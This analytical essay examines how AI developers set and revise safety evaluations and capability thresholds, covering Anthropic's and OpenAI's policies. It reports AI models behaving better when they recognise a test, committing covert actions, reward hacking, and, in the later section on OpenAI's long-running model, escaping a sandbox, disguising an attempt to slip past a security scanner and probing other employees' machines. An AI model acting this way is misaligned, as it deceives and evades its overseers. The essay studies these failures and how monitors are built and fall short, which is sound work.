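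In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs, which means at least 16% of the full benchmark was flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

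Checks that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is, while memorized answers make it look more capable. A developer can't assume these errors cancel out. If a hacking test had the same faults, the bad checks would be more dangerous, because they could keep a capable model's score below the threshold.

The choice of problems to audit also affects which errors are found. OpenAI examined problems that models often failed, so it was likely to find checks that were too strict. The team in the hacking example looked only at solved tasks, so it could find only faults that had raised the score. To get an accurate score, an auditor has to examine both successes and failures.

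### A trial of models that developers had already surpassed

A written biology test can't show whether a model would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. The most direct way to find out is to give the model to only some of the beginners in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues (2026) did in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet, on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

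Of the novices with AI models, 4 out of 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 out of 76 (6.6%) of those without. With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from about a 10-percentage-point decrease in the completion rate to a 7-point increase. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

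The trial therefore gives no evidence that the models helped novices to finish, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit. The hacking example limited help to a novice to one percentage point. Researchers would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase that small from a starting rate of 6.6%. A developer can therefore fix such a claim in advance without having a realistic way to test it.

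Hong and colleagues had preregistered the trial, but that couldn't keep the tested models from becoming outdated. Participants used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. On METR's measure, the time horizon was about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR measures performance on software tasks, so these figures don't show that the newer model would have helped anyone in a laboratory, but a trial of older models can't rule it out.

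If a company's rules required a trial like this before every release, the company would have to delay each model for months or rely on results from an earlier model. A slow trial is more useful for checking a fast test. Researchers can give the fast test to the same models and see whether those with higher scores also help people more in the laboratory. They would still need to repeat the comparison occasionally, because a more capable model might explain laboratory technique in ways earlier models could not.

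### When every task is too easy

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR can estimate it only if the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. If the model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to locate that length.

In 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours could not have used those tasks to determine whether Mythos Preview had reached that point.

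A test can reach this limit quickly. METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at about one hour. When METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026, about 13 months later, the horizon had reached 16 hours, an increase of four doublings, and tasks that had been ample were now inadequate.

When a model can do even the hardest tasks in a test, the test still puts a lower bound on the model's capability, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer could write a rule that treats the danger threshold as crossed whenever the test can no longer measure the model, though it would then sometimes add safeguards that the model doesn't need. If it keeps treating uncertain scores as evidence that a model is below the threshold, the test will become less protective as models improve.

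### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Developers can then learn less and less from the score about how the model behaves in use, even though the criterion hasn't changed.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that a user needs. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written principles against this behaviour before acting. Across more than 180 test environments, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

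After the training, however, the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being evaluated, covert actions became rarer with more awareness and more common with less. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better conduct, although the researchers could not determine how much.

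Test results can mislead developers if a model behaves better when it believes it is being tested. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it believes it is in a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in about 1.1% of them. If it mistakes 10% of ordinary use for a test, users will see it misbehave about 4.5% of the time. A developer that had set its limit at 2% would release the model in good faith, even though it exceeds that limit in ordinary use.

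In 2026 Anthropic simulated a situation from a cybersecurity incident in which its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken harmful actions, and placed two newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic considered concerning. Every time one of them did, it had first stated that its environment was simulated.

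The newer models might have held back if they had believed the targets were real. If so, the simulation exaggerated the danger, whereas awareness of being tested made models look safer in the OpenAI and Apollo study. Anthropic was cautious about drawing real-world conclusions because the models were right that the environment was a simulation. But a model that is willing to attack whenever it thinks the setting is artificial could do real damage if it is wrong.

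A model's awareness that it is being tested can raise or lower its score, depending on the behaviour and on what the model infers from being in a test, so a developer can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed margin to every score. Evaluators also can't rely on what a model writes to detect this awareness, since it might recognise a test without mentioning it.

### From single prompts to whole conversations

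Some tests leave out the situation in which harm is most likely. Many safety evaluations send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses. Anthropic criticised this approach in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse at first, then comply after several follow-up questions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question looks harmless, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

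Anthropic recommends using a second AI model to simulate the user. The second model's messages depend on the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

The same pass mark means something different for conversations than for single prompts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving an inappropriate answer to any one message. If the chances are independent, it will give at least one inappropriate answer in about 18% of 20-message conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice the figure could be higher, because a determined user learns from each refusal. A developer that kept a 2% limit when it moved from testing single prompts to testing conversations would therefore have made its standard far stricter.

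Cisco compared single-message attacks on AI models with attacks spread over several messages. Depending on the model, the single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, and the longer ones between 8% and 88%. The two kinds of test also ranked the models differently. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. But if the ranking result is right, a developer can't correct a single-message test by subtracting a standard amount from every model's score.

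Refusal is also an incomplete measure of safety. Anthropic notes that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, even though a person in distress may need a sympathetic reply and directions to human help. It wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A developer that had fixed only a minimum refusal rate would have no reason to count unnecessary refusals.

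### Working to the letter of a test

Haddon-Cave began his 2017 speech with a story about a convent school. A nun has left a note beside a bowl of apples telling the pupils to take only one, because God is watching. A pupil has left another note beside a bowl of cookies at the other end of the counter, saying they may take all they want, since "God is watching the apples".

A fixed criterion can have the same effect on an organisation. Staff know what the reviewers will examine, so they put their effort there. Haddon-Cave found that military contractors often wrote safety cases to satisfy the rules, and that auditors checked whether the contractors had followed the process rather than whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, later investigated the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended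 to follow paper trails and seldom considered whether the safety case was adequate.

AI developers have a more direct way to pass a test without meeting its purpose, because they can train a model on similar questions. Anthropic warns of "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to pass without showing the behaviour that evaluators wanted to measure. For example, many evaluators use another AI model to grade the answers, and that model may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

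A test score can mislead even if nobody looks for a shortcut. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all equally safe, and releases the one with the best score on a fixed safety test. If the scores differ only by chance and follow a normal distribution, the released version will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, although it is no safer than the others. A new set of questions would remove this advantage, which is one reason to follow Anthropic's advice to use fresh and varied test data. Keeping part of the test secret helps for the same reason, as long as the developer doesn't use that part to choose between versions.

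A developer still has reason to set targets, because without a criterion it can put its effort anywhere or make none. But the more it trains and selects its models to pass a particular test, the less anyone can learn from a pass about situations that the test leaves out.

### Could a better first draft have avoided these errors?

People could have avoided many of these mistakes with what they knew at the time. The Nimrod engineers could have inspected the hot pipe and checked the history of fuel leaks. For SWE-bench Verified, a second group of programmers could have written their own repairs and seen whether the automatic checks accepted them. The designers of single-prompt chatbot tests knew that people would have conversations with the chatbots. These cases needed more careful work before the criterion was fixed, including review by a critic with enough time to do it properly.

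Other errors were predictable, though their timing was not. METR's staff knew how long their longest tasks were, so they could expect a model to complete most of them eventually. A developer can deal with this by setting validity conditions when it adopts a test. For example, it could stop using the test as evidence that a model is weak once a model solves 80% of the longest tasks, or after 12 months. It could also reconsider its argument if a model mentions being tested in more than a stated share of its answers, or if the test questions turn up in the model's training data. The figures would be rough guesses, but the developer would at least have to reconsider the argument before a failure forced it to.

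Errors that nobody could have foreseen are harder to identify, because almost anything looks predictable afterwards. One plausible example is that evaluation awareness affects models in different ways. After the OpenAI and Apollo study, a careful developer might have assumed that recognising a test makes a model behave better, and written a rule that adjusted every score accordingly. That rule might have made the results less accurate for the newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation.

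A developer can't write a specific validity condition for a problem it hasn't imagined. It can only give someone the authority to reopen the argument for a reason that isn't on the list of conditions. That person could also reopen it because a test gave an inconvenient result.

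## What happened when AI companies set capability thresholds in advance?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published capability thresholds in 2023, before either had a model near the highest thresholds. Both kept the power to rewrite their policies. By late 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop work whenever its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI had declared a model "Critical", the top level in its policy, and released it with restrictions.

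### Anthropic's first commitments

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy built on if-then commitments. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and promised to pause if a model needed a set that wasn't ready.

Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes two of Anthropic's AI safety levels. An ASL-2 model can give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use one. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to block dangerous answers and protect the model better against theft. If it couldn't do so at once, it had to find a stopgap, such as delaying the release or deliberately weakening the model.

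Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) explains that it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models several generations away, and that it hoped to fill in the higher levels once it knew more. But it had already fixed the consequence for every level, so it had promised to stop at ASL-4 unless it met a standard it hadn't yet written.

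Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy its policy and that governments would draw on it for legislation. When a model reached a threshold, the company would show the evidence to governments and rivals and ask them to act too. It already suspected that it couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, such as protection against misuse by state-backed attackers, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them.

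In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic listed its capability thresholds separately from the safeguards they triggered. It also lengthened the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six, and disclosed that it had finished an earlier set of evaluations three days late. An escape clause in the new version allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act.

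### The safeguards of May 2025

In February 2025, some of Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae, he told staff to take the time they needed. They tested the model for almost a week, decided it was less capable than they had feared, and released it slightly late. Anthropic's safety policy gave the staff a recognised reason to delay the launch. But the delay was short and the result favoured the company, so the episode doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears.

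Three months later, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, was below the ASL-3 threshold. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. To meet the standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it considered the cost to the business reasonable.

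Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like it. Researchers could build the classifiers, but other staff had to fit them into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and rule on exemption requests. Most of these people had other priorities, and the public commitment gave them a shared goal. Anthropic also wrote a report explaining why its safeguards met the standard, and staff who later wanted to loosen a filter knew they would have to justify the change in the next update. Even so, Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

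The commitment on security was less clear. In version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to cover such insiders, and he thinks stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take this explanation on trust when it narrowed the standard a week before it had to meet it.

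### Neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous

Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be easier to recognise. By February 2026, its models passed most of the quick, easy-to-run biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous and arrived after the company had built stronger models. It calls this situation the "zone of ambiguity".

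The ambiguity did little harm to Anthropic's own decision in May 2025, because the company could assume the model was dangerous and turn on its filters. It was a bigger problem for persuading governments or rivals to accept burdensome restrictions, because they will want positive evidence of danger. Nine months after applying ASL-3, Anthropic still had no such evidence that Karnofsky found compelling.

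Assuming the worst is also practical only while a company can provide the safeguards. Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4, but its staff took it to mean protecting model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from state-backed thieves. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that its own highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The company could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose and rewrote the policy instead.

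### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to hold back training and release, whatever its rivals did, until its safeguards matched its models' capabilities. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

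Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards in operation. It also kept a map from capabilities to safeguards, but as a recommendation for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic planned to do regardless of others. At the higher levels, Anthropic recommends that developers make a case that their risks are low, and lets them choose the measures. It thinks every company should have to produce such a safety case for the most dangerous models, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't produce one itself.

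One addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment, which means getting models to behave as people intend. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as nonbinding. Anthropic also began publishing risk reports every three to six months. In a risk report, the developer states how large it thinks the risk is, without having to conclude that it meets a standard. Anthropic's reports also describe any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, but Anthropic's models in February 2026 did not yet require this, and the company was only piloting such reviews.

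The February text is no longer in force. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists later changes to the policy, including updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to how the company reviews and redacts its risk reports.

Anthropic soon had to apply the threshold for AI research, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a technical report stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, in a filing before its stock market listing, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on what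 it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research was heading.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI raised the pace about 1.8 times, just short of the threshold. Applying the same percentage to the whole range gives about 1.2 to 2.6 times. Anthropic resolved the uncertainty cautiously, as it had in May 2025, but under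 version 3.0 it had much less to lose by doing so.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the drafting of version 3.0 and had been pushing for it since February 2025. Unlike many people who accept the change reluctantly, he thinks the new policy is better.

Karnofsky argues that it is hard to make good promises about an unfamiliar technology. A rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted well, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. To reach ASL-3, for example, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, such as limiting how much data could leave its network. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks, though he has no measurement of how much was lost.

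Karnofsky also argues that unreachable commitments distort a company's assessment of risk. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision as a result. Planning also suffered because nobody could see a realistic way to meet ASL-4. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline was far away. Karnofsky wanted the policy changed, so he isn't a neutral witness, but one would expect this pressure when a company judges for itself whether it must take a step that could badly damage it.

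A promise with these drawbacks might still be worth keeping if the pause did enough good. Karnofsky thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would usually do little. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back, but each is tempted to go ahead. He believes some companies close behind Anthropic would treat its pause as an opportunity. He also thinks that governments would probably see the pause as alarmist while the evidence remained ambiguous, and that a company has more influence when it proposes a general slowdown from the lead. He accepts that pausing alone could one day be right, but doubts he could write down the conditions in advance.

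He concludes that a company should publish ambitious but achievable goals, and describe its risks without promising in advance to stop if they are too high. He thinks the old policy worked mainly because staff didn't want to miss a goal their leaders had announced publicly, and that a roadmap can have the same effect.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, to find ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such flaws, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. It had fixed both the comparison and the deadline in advance. But Anthropic also chose the goal, had moderate confidence of reaching it, and judged the result itself, so its success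 is little evidence of how well a roadmap works when a goal becomes hard to keep.

### What critics objected to

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, and others objected that a promise means little if the company that made it can rewrite it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the revision took a year of hard work. He admits that Anthropic is responsible for people thinking the commitment was firmer than it was.

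The year of work shows that the old policy had some influence inside the company, but it doesn't answer the objection. Outsiders had relied on the policy to apply when a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic removed the commitment before declaring that any model had reached that point, so nobody found out whether the company would have honored it.

Anthropic could instead have kept the old policy and used the escape clause when needed. Karnofsky decided that this would set a worse example, because other companies would learn that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also doubted that using the clause would alarm anyone. But Anthropic would have had to tell the public that AI, including its own models, had become dangerous and that it was going ahead anyway. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to explain its reasoning in a risk report and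 compare its safeguards with its competitors' if it proceeds with a high-risk system. This takes some of the same candour, but Anthropic no longer has to admit that it is breaking a promise.

Much then depends on the quality of the reports, and Karnofsky concedes that the policy doesn't guarantee it. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the weaker ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less confident. He values the reports published so far, which he says often reveal embarrassing or alarming information, but he doesn't see how anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a company to game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's Senate Bill 53 separate from its own policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will give regulators one document and use another for its real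 decisions.

Mowshowitz has a similar doubt about Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely. Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Anyone can check an if-then commitment against a test result, at least roughly, but this assurance depends entirely on Amodei's judgement.

### Ignorance and competition

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the evidence about risk was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the higher levels required safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. Only the first reason is about what people understood about AI, and the other two are about what Anthropic could realistically do while its rivals carried on and governments did nothing.

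To see how much each reason contributed, suppose tests could show exactly when a model became able to help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic would then know when its ASL-4 commitment applied, but it still couldn't stop state-backed thieves by itself, and its rivals would still gain on it during a pause. If the tests stayed ambiguous but Anthropic had no rivals, it could treat doubtful models as over the threshold, as it did in May 2025, and wait for better evidence or better security.

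This suggests that competition was the main reason for removing the commitment to pause. Ignorance better explains why Anthropic now describes risk in reports and relies less on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The two reasons are connected, since ambiguous evidence makes it harder to persuade governments to restrain everyone. But they call for different remedies. A developer that discovers its biology test is poor should replace it. If it discovers that keeping a promise would put it too far behind its competitors, a better test won't help, and the developer has learned nothing about how dangerous its models are.

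So version 3.0 is weaker evidence for adaptive criteria than it first appears. Karnofsky's worry about security priorities is a real example of learning that a criterion was misdirecting effort, but Anthropic could have addressed it by rewriting only the ASL-3 security standard.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply its written rule for its most dangerous models. The company first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

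OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. In April 2025 it hadn't yet specified which safeguards would be adequate, and its framework required it to halt further development until it had. Like Anthropic, it had fixed the consequence for the highest level but left the safeguards to be defined later. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

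OpenAI moved from its High threshold to Critical, the next one up, in about seven months. It first treated a new model as High for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, and named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. A developer that started building new safeguards only when it reached High, and needed nine months to build them, would have finished too late.

OpenAI began responding before the formal decision. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, and paused internal Astra work that didn't meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The two-week pause applied to training that prepared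 its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

These pauses can't be attributed entirely to the threshold. OpenAI announced the training pause after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Axios reported that OpenAI also planned to rewrite its safety rules as a result. Managers might have stopped the training after such an incident regardless of what the framework required.

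OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after it rated the model Critical. It limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the restrictions over time.

The threshold OpenAI had written in advance made it respond to a dangerous capability but let it choose most of the response. The framework required safeguards while the model was still in development, and the declaration that Astra might be Critical gave staff a published reason to stop work that fell short of that requirement. But the company decided during the summer how long to pause, which controls were strong enough to resume, who would get the full version, and when it could relax the limits. It also judged for itself whether it had met its own standard.

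Anthropic had abandoned its strictest commitment partly because it expected to be unable to meet it. OpenAI's experience shows that a company can also declare its highest threshold crossed and carry on after a few weeks, if it can decide for itself which safeguards are adequate. It doesn't show whether the safeguards around Astra were adequate, which depends on how well they withstand determined attackers.

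### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

By autumn 2026 Anthropic was slowing down too, though no commitment required it to. In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies needed to improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he proposed principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

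Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, a Reuters report, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, paused the general release of new frontier models.

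In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, Anthropic was giving up a sizeable part of any lead it had, which Karnofsky had advised against promising in advance.

The new threshold for AI research didn't cause this delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, two weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. The commentary also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders still can't tell whether the security work needed six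 weeks or six months.

The other step looks more like a fixed rule. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve later ones, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on the next. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei adopted the wait as an experiment and said that Anthropic might lengthen it. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in legislation.

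The delay to research depends on how much the new model would have helped. If researchers work 20% faster with the new model than with its predecessor, 14 days of work with the older model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back a little over two days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 10 to 15 days. If the new model made research ten times faster, the 14-day wait would set them back nearly 13 days. The rule slows a company most when AI is contributing most to its own improvement, which is when Amodei thinks development needs to be slowed, but the delay can never exceed two weeks per model.

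The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of models to reach the capabilities he fears. Six waits would total 12 weeks, which he thinks is far too little time to make such systems safe. The rule also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei named nobody to check that staff observe the wait, although he suggested that an outside evaluator could judge where safety work ends.

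Amodei's proposals for legislation go further than either step. They include a ban on training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. This would restore the consequence that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February and apply it to competitors too, which fits the view that competition was the main obstacle. Anthropic had lobbied for less. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill it was promoting in Congress in October would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

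## What does revising evaluations after each failure achieve, and what does it cost?

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI companies should adopt incomplete safety practices early, try them out and keep improving them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the essay in December 2024, a few weeks before he joined Anthropic full-time.

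### Karnofsky's case for starting early

Regulators in older industries know roughly what they are looking for. American nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and drug regulators ask for trials that measure effects chosen beforehand. Much of the concern about AI involves models that don't exist yet, so there are no accidents to count and no proven safety programmes to copy. Research could eventually fill the gap, but judging by the history of other industries, Karnofsky thinks this could easily take decades. He finds both halting AI development for that long and leaving it unrestricted in the meantime unappealing and unrealistic.

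Karnofsky would rather have companies manage risk the way they build products, and some had already begun to. Google DeepMind called its 2024 safety framework exploratory, OpenAI labeled its own "Beta", and Anthropic described its first policy as a best guess. Karnofsky accepts that these commitments were vague and thinly justified. But he thinks that without them, companies would probably have put off managing the risks until they understood them better, rather than write rigorous rules.

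Karnofsky attaches conditions to this. Companies should say plainly that their practices are preliminary, so that nobody mistakes them for the kind of assurance a nuclear operator gives. They should also revise these practices often and in public, list the important open questions, and eventually resolve them. He asks critics to judge companies on these points more than on rigour. He found few public revisions when he wrote, so the companies weren't doing well by this standard. Governments can't revise laws so easily, so he suggests that they require broad features such as outside audits and leave the details to companies. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

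The comparison with products is limited because a failed safeguard can harm people who never used the product, whereas when an early version of an app fails, its users complain and the company repairs it. Karnofsky's proposal doesn't require anyone to be harmed, though, because a company can also revise its practices after a failed test or new research. How much harm the method involves therefore depends on what kind of failure prompts each revision.

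The effect of revising evaluations after each failure also depends on what a company does before it has seen any failure. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's description of its safety approach favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company that followed such a rule would often get its first convincing evidence of danger after release.

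### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes in detail how OpenAI revised its evaluations. OpenAI had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then gave staff limited, monitored use of the model.

During this period the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training small language models and had been told to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's rules, which told entrants to submit their work to a public website. Its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, should have prevented this, but the model found a weakness after an hour of searching and published the results. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another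 case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its next attempt and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

Many safety controls allow or block one action at a time. They work poorly for a model like this because each step may look acceptable even though the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

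OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had not observed any serious circumvention.

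OpenAI described only one test of the new safeguards, the replay, and did not say how many situations it replayed, what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught before and after the changes, or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. It said that doing better on the new evaluations made the model safer in real use, but published no supporting data.

OpenAI also made the "low severity" judgement itself. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other running machines for no good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated these cases more serious.

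Even so, the episode supports part of Karnofsky's position. OpenAI found these failures by watching the model work, after its fixed evaluations had missed them. A stricter pass mark would not have helped if none of the tests gave the model hours to look for a way out.

### Why replaying old cases isn't enough

Suppose engineers have records of 20 incidents and write a rule that blocks exactly those 20 actions. The rule will catch every incident when they replay the records, but it will miss almost anything new. OpenAI's monitor is surely less crude, but engineers who have studied a set of failures will choose settings that suit those failures, and replaying the same set can't show how well the settings work on others.

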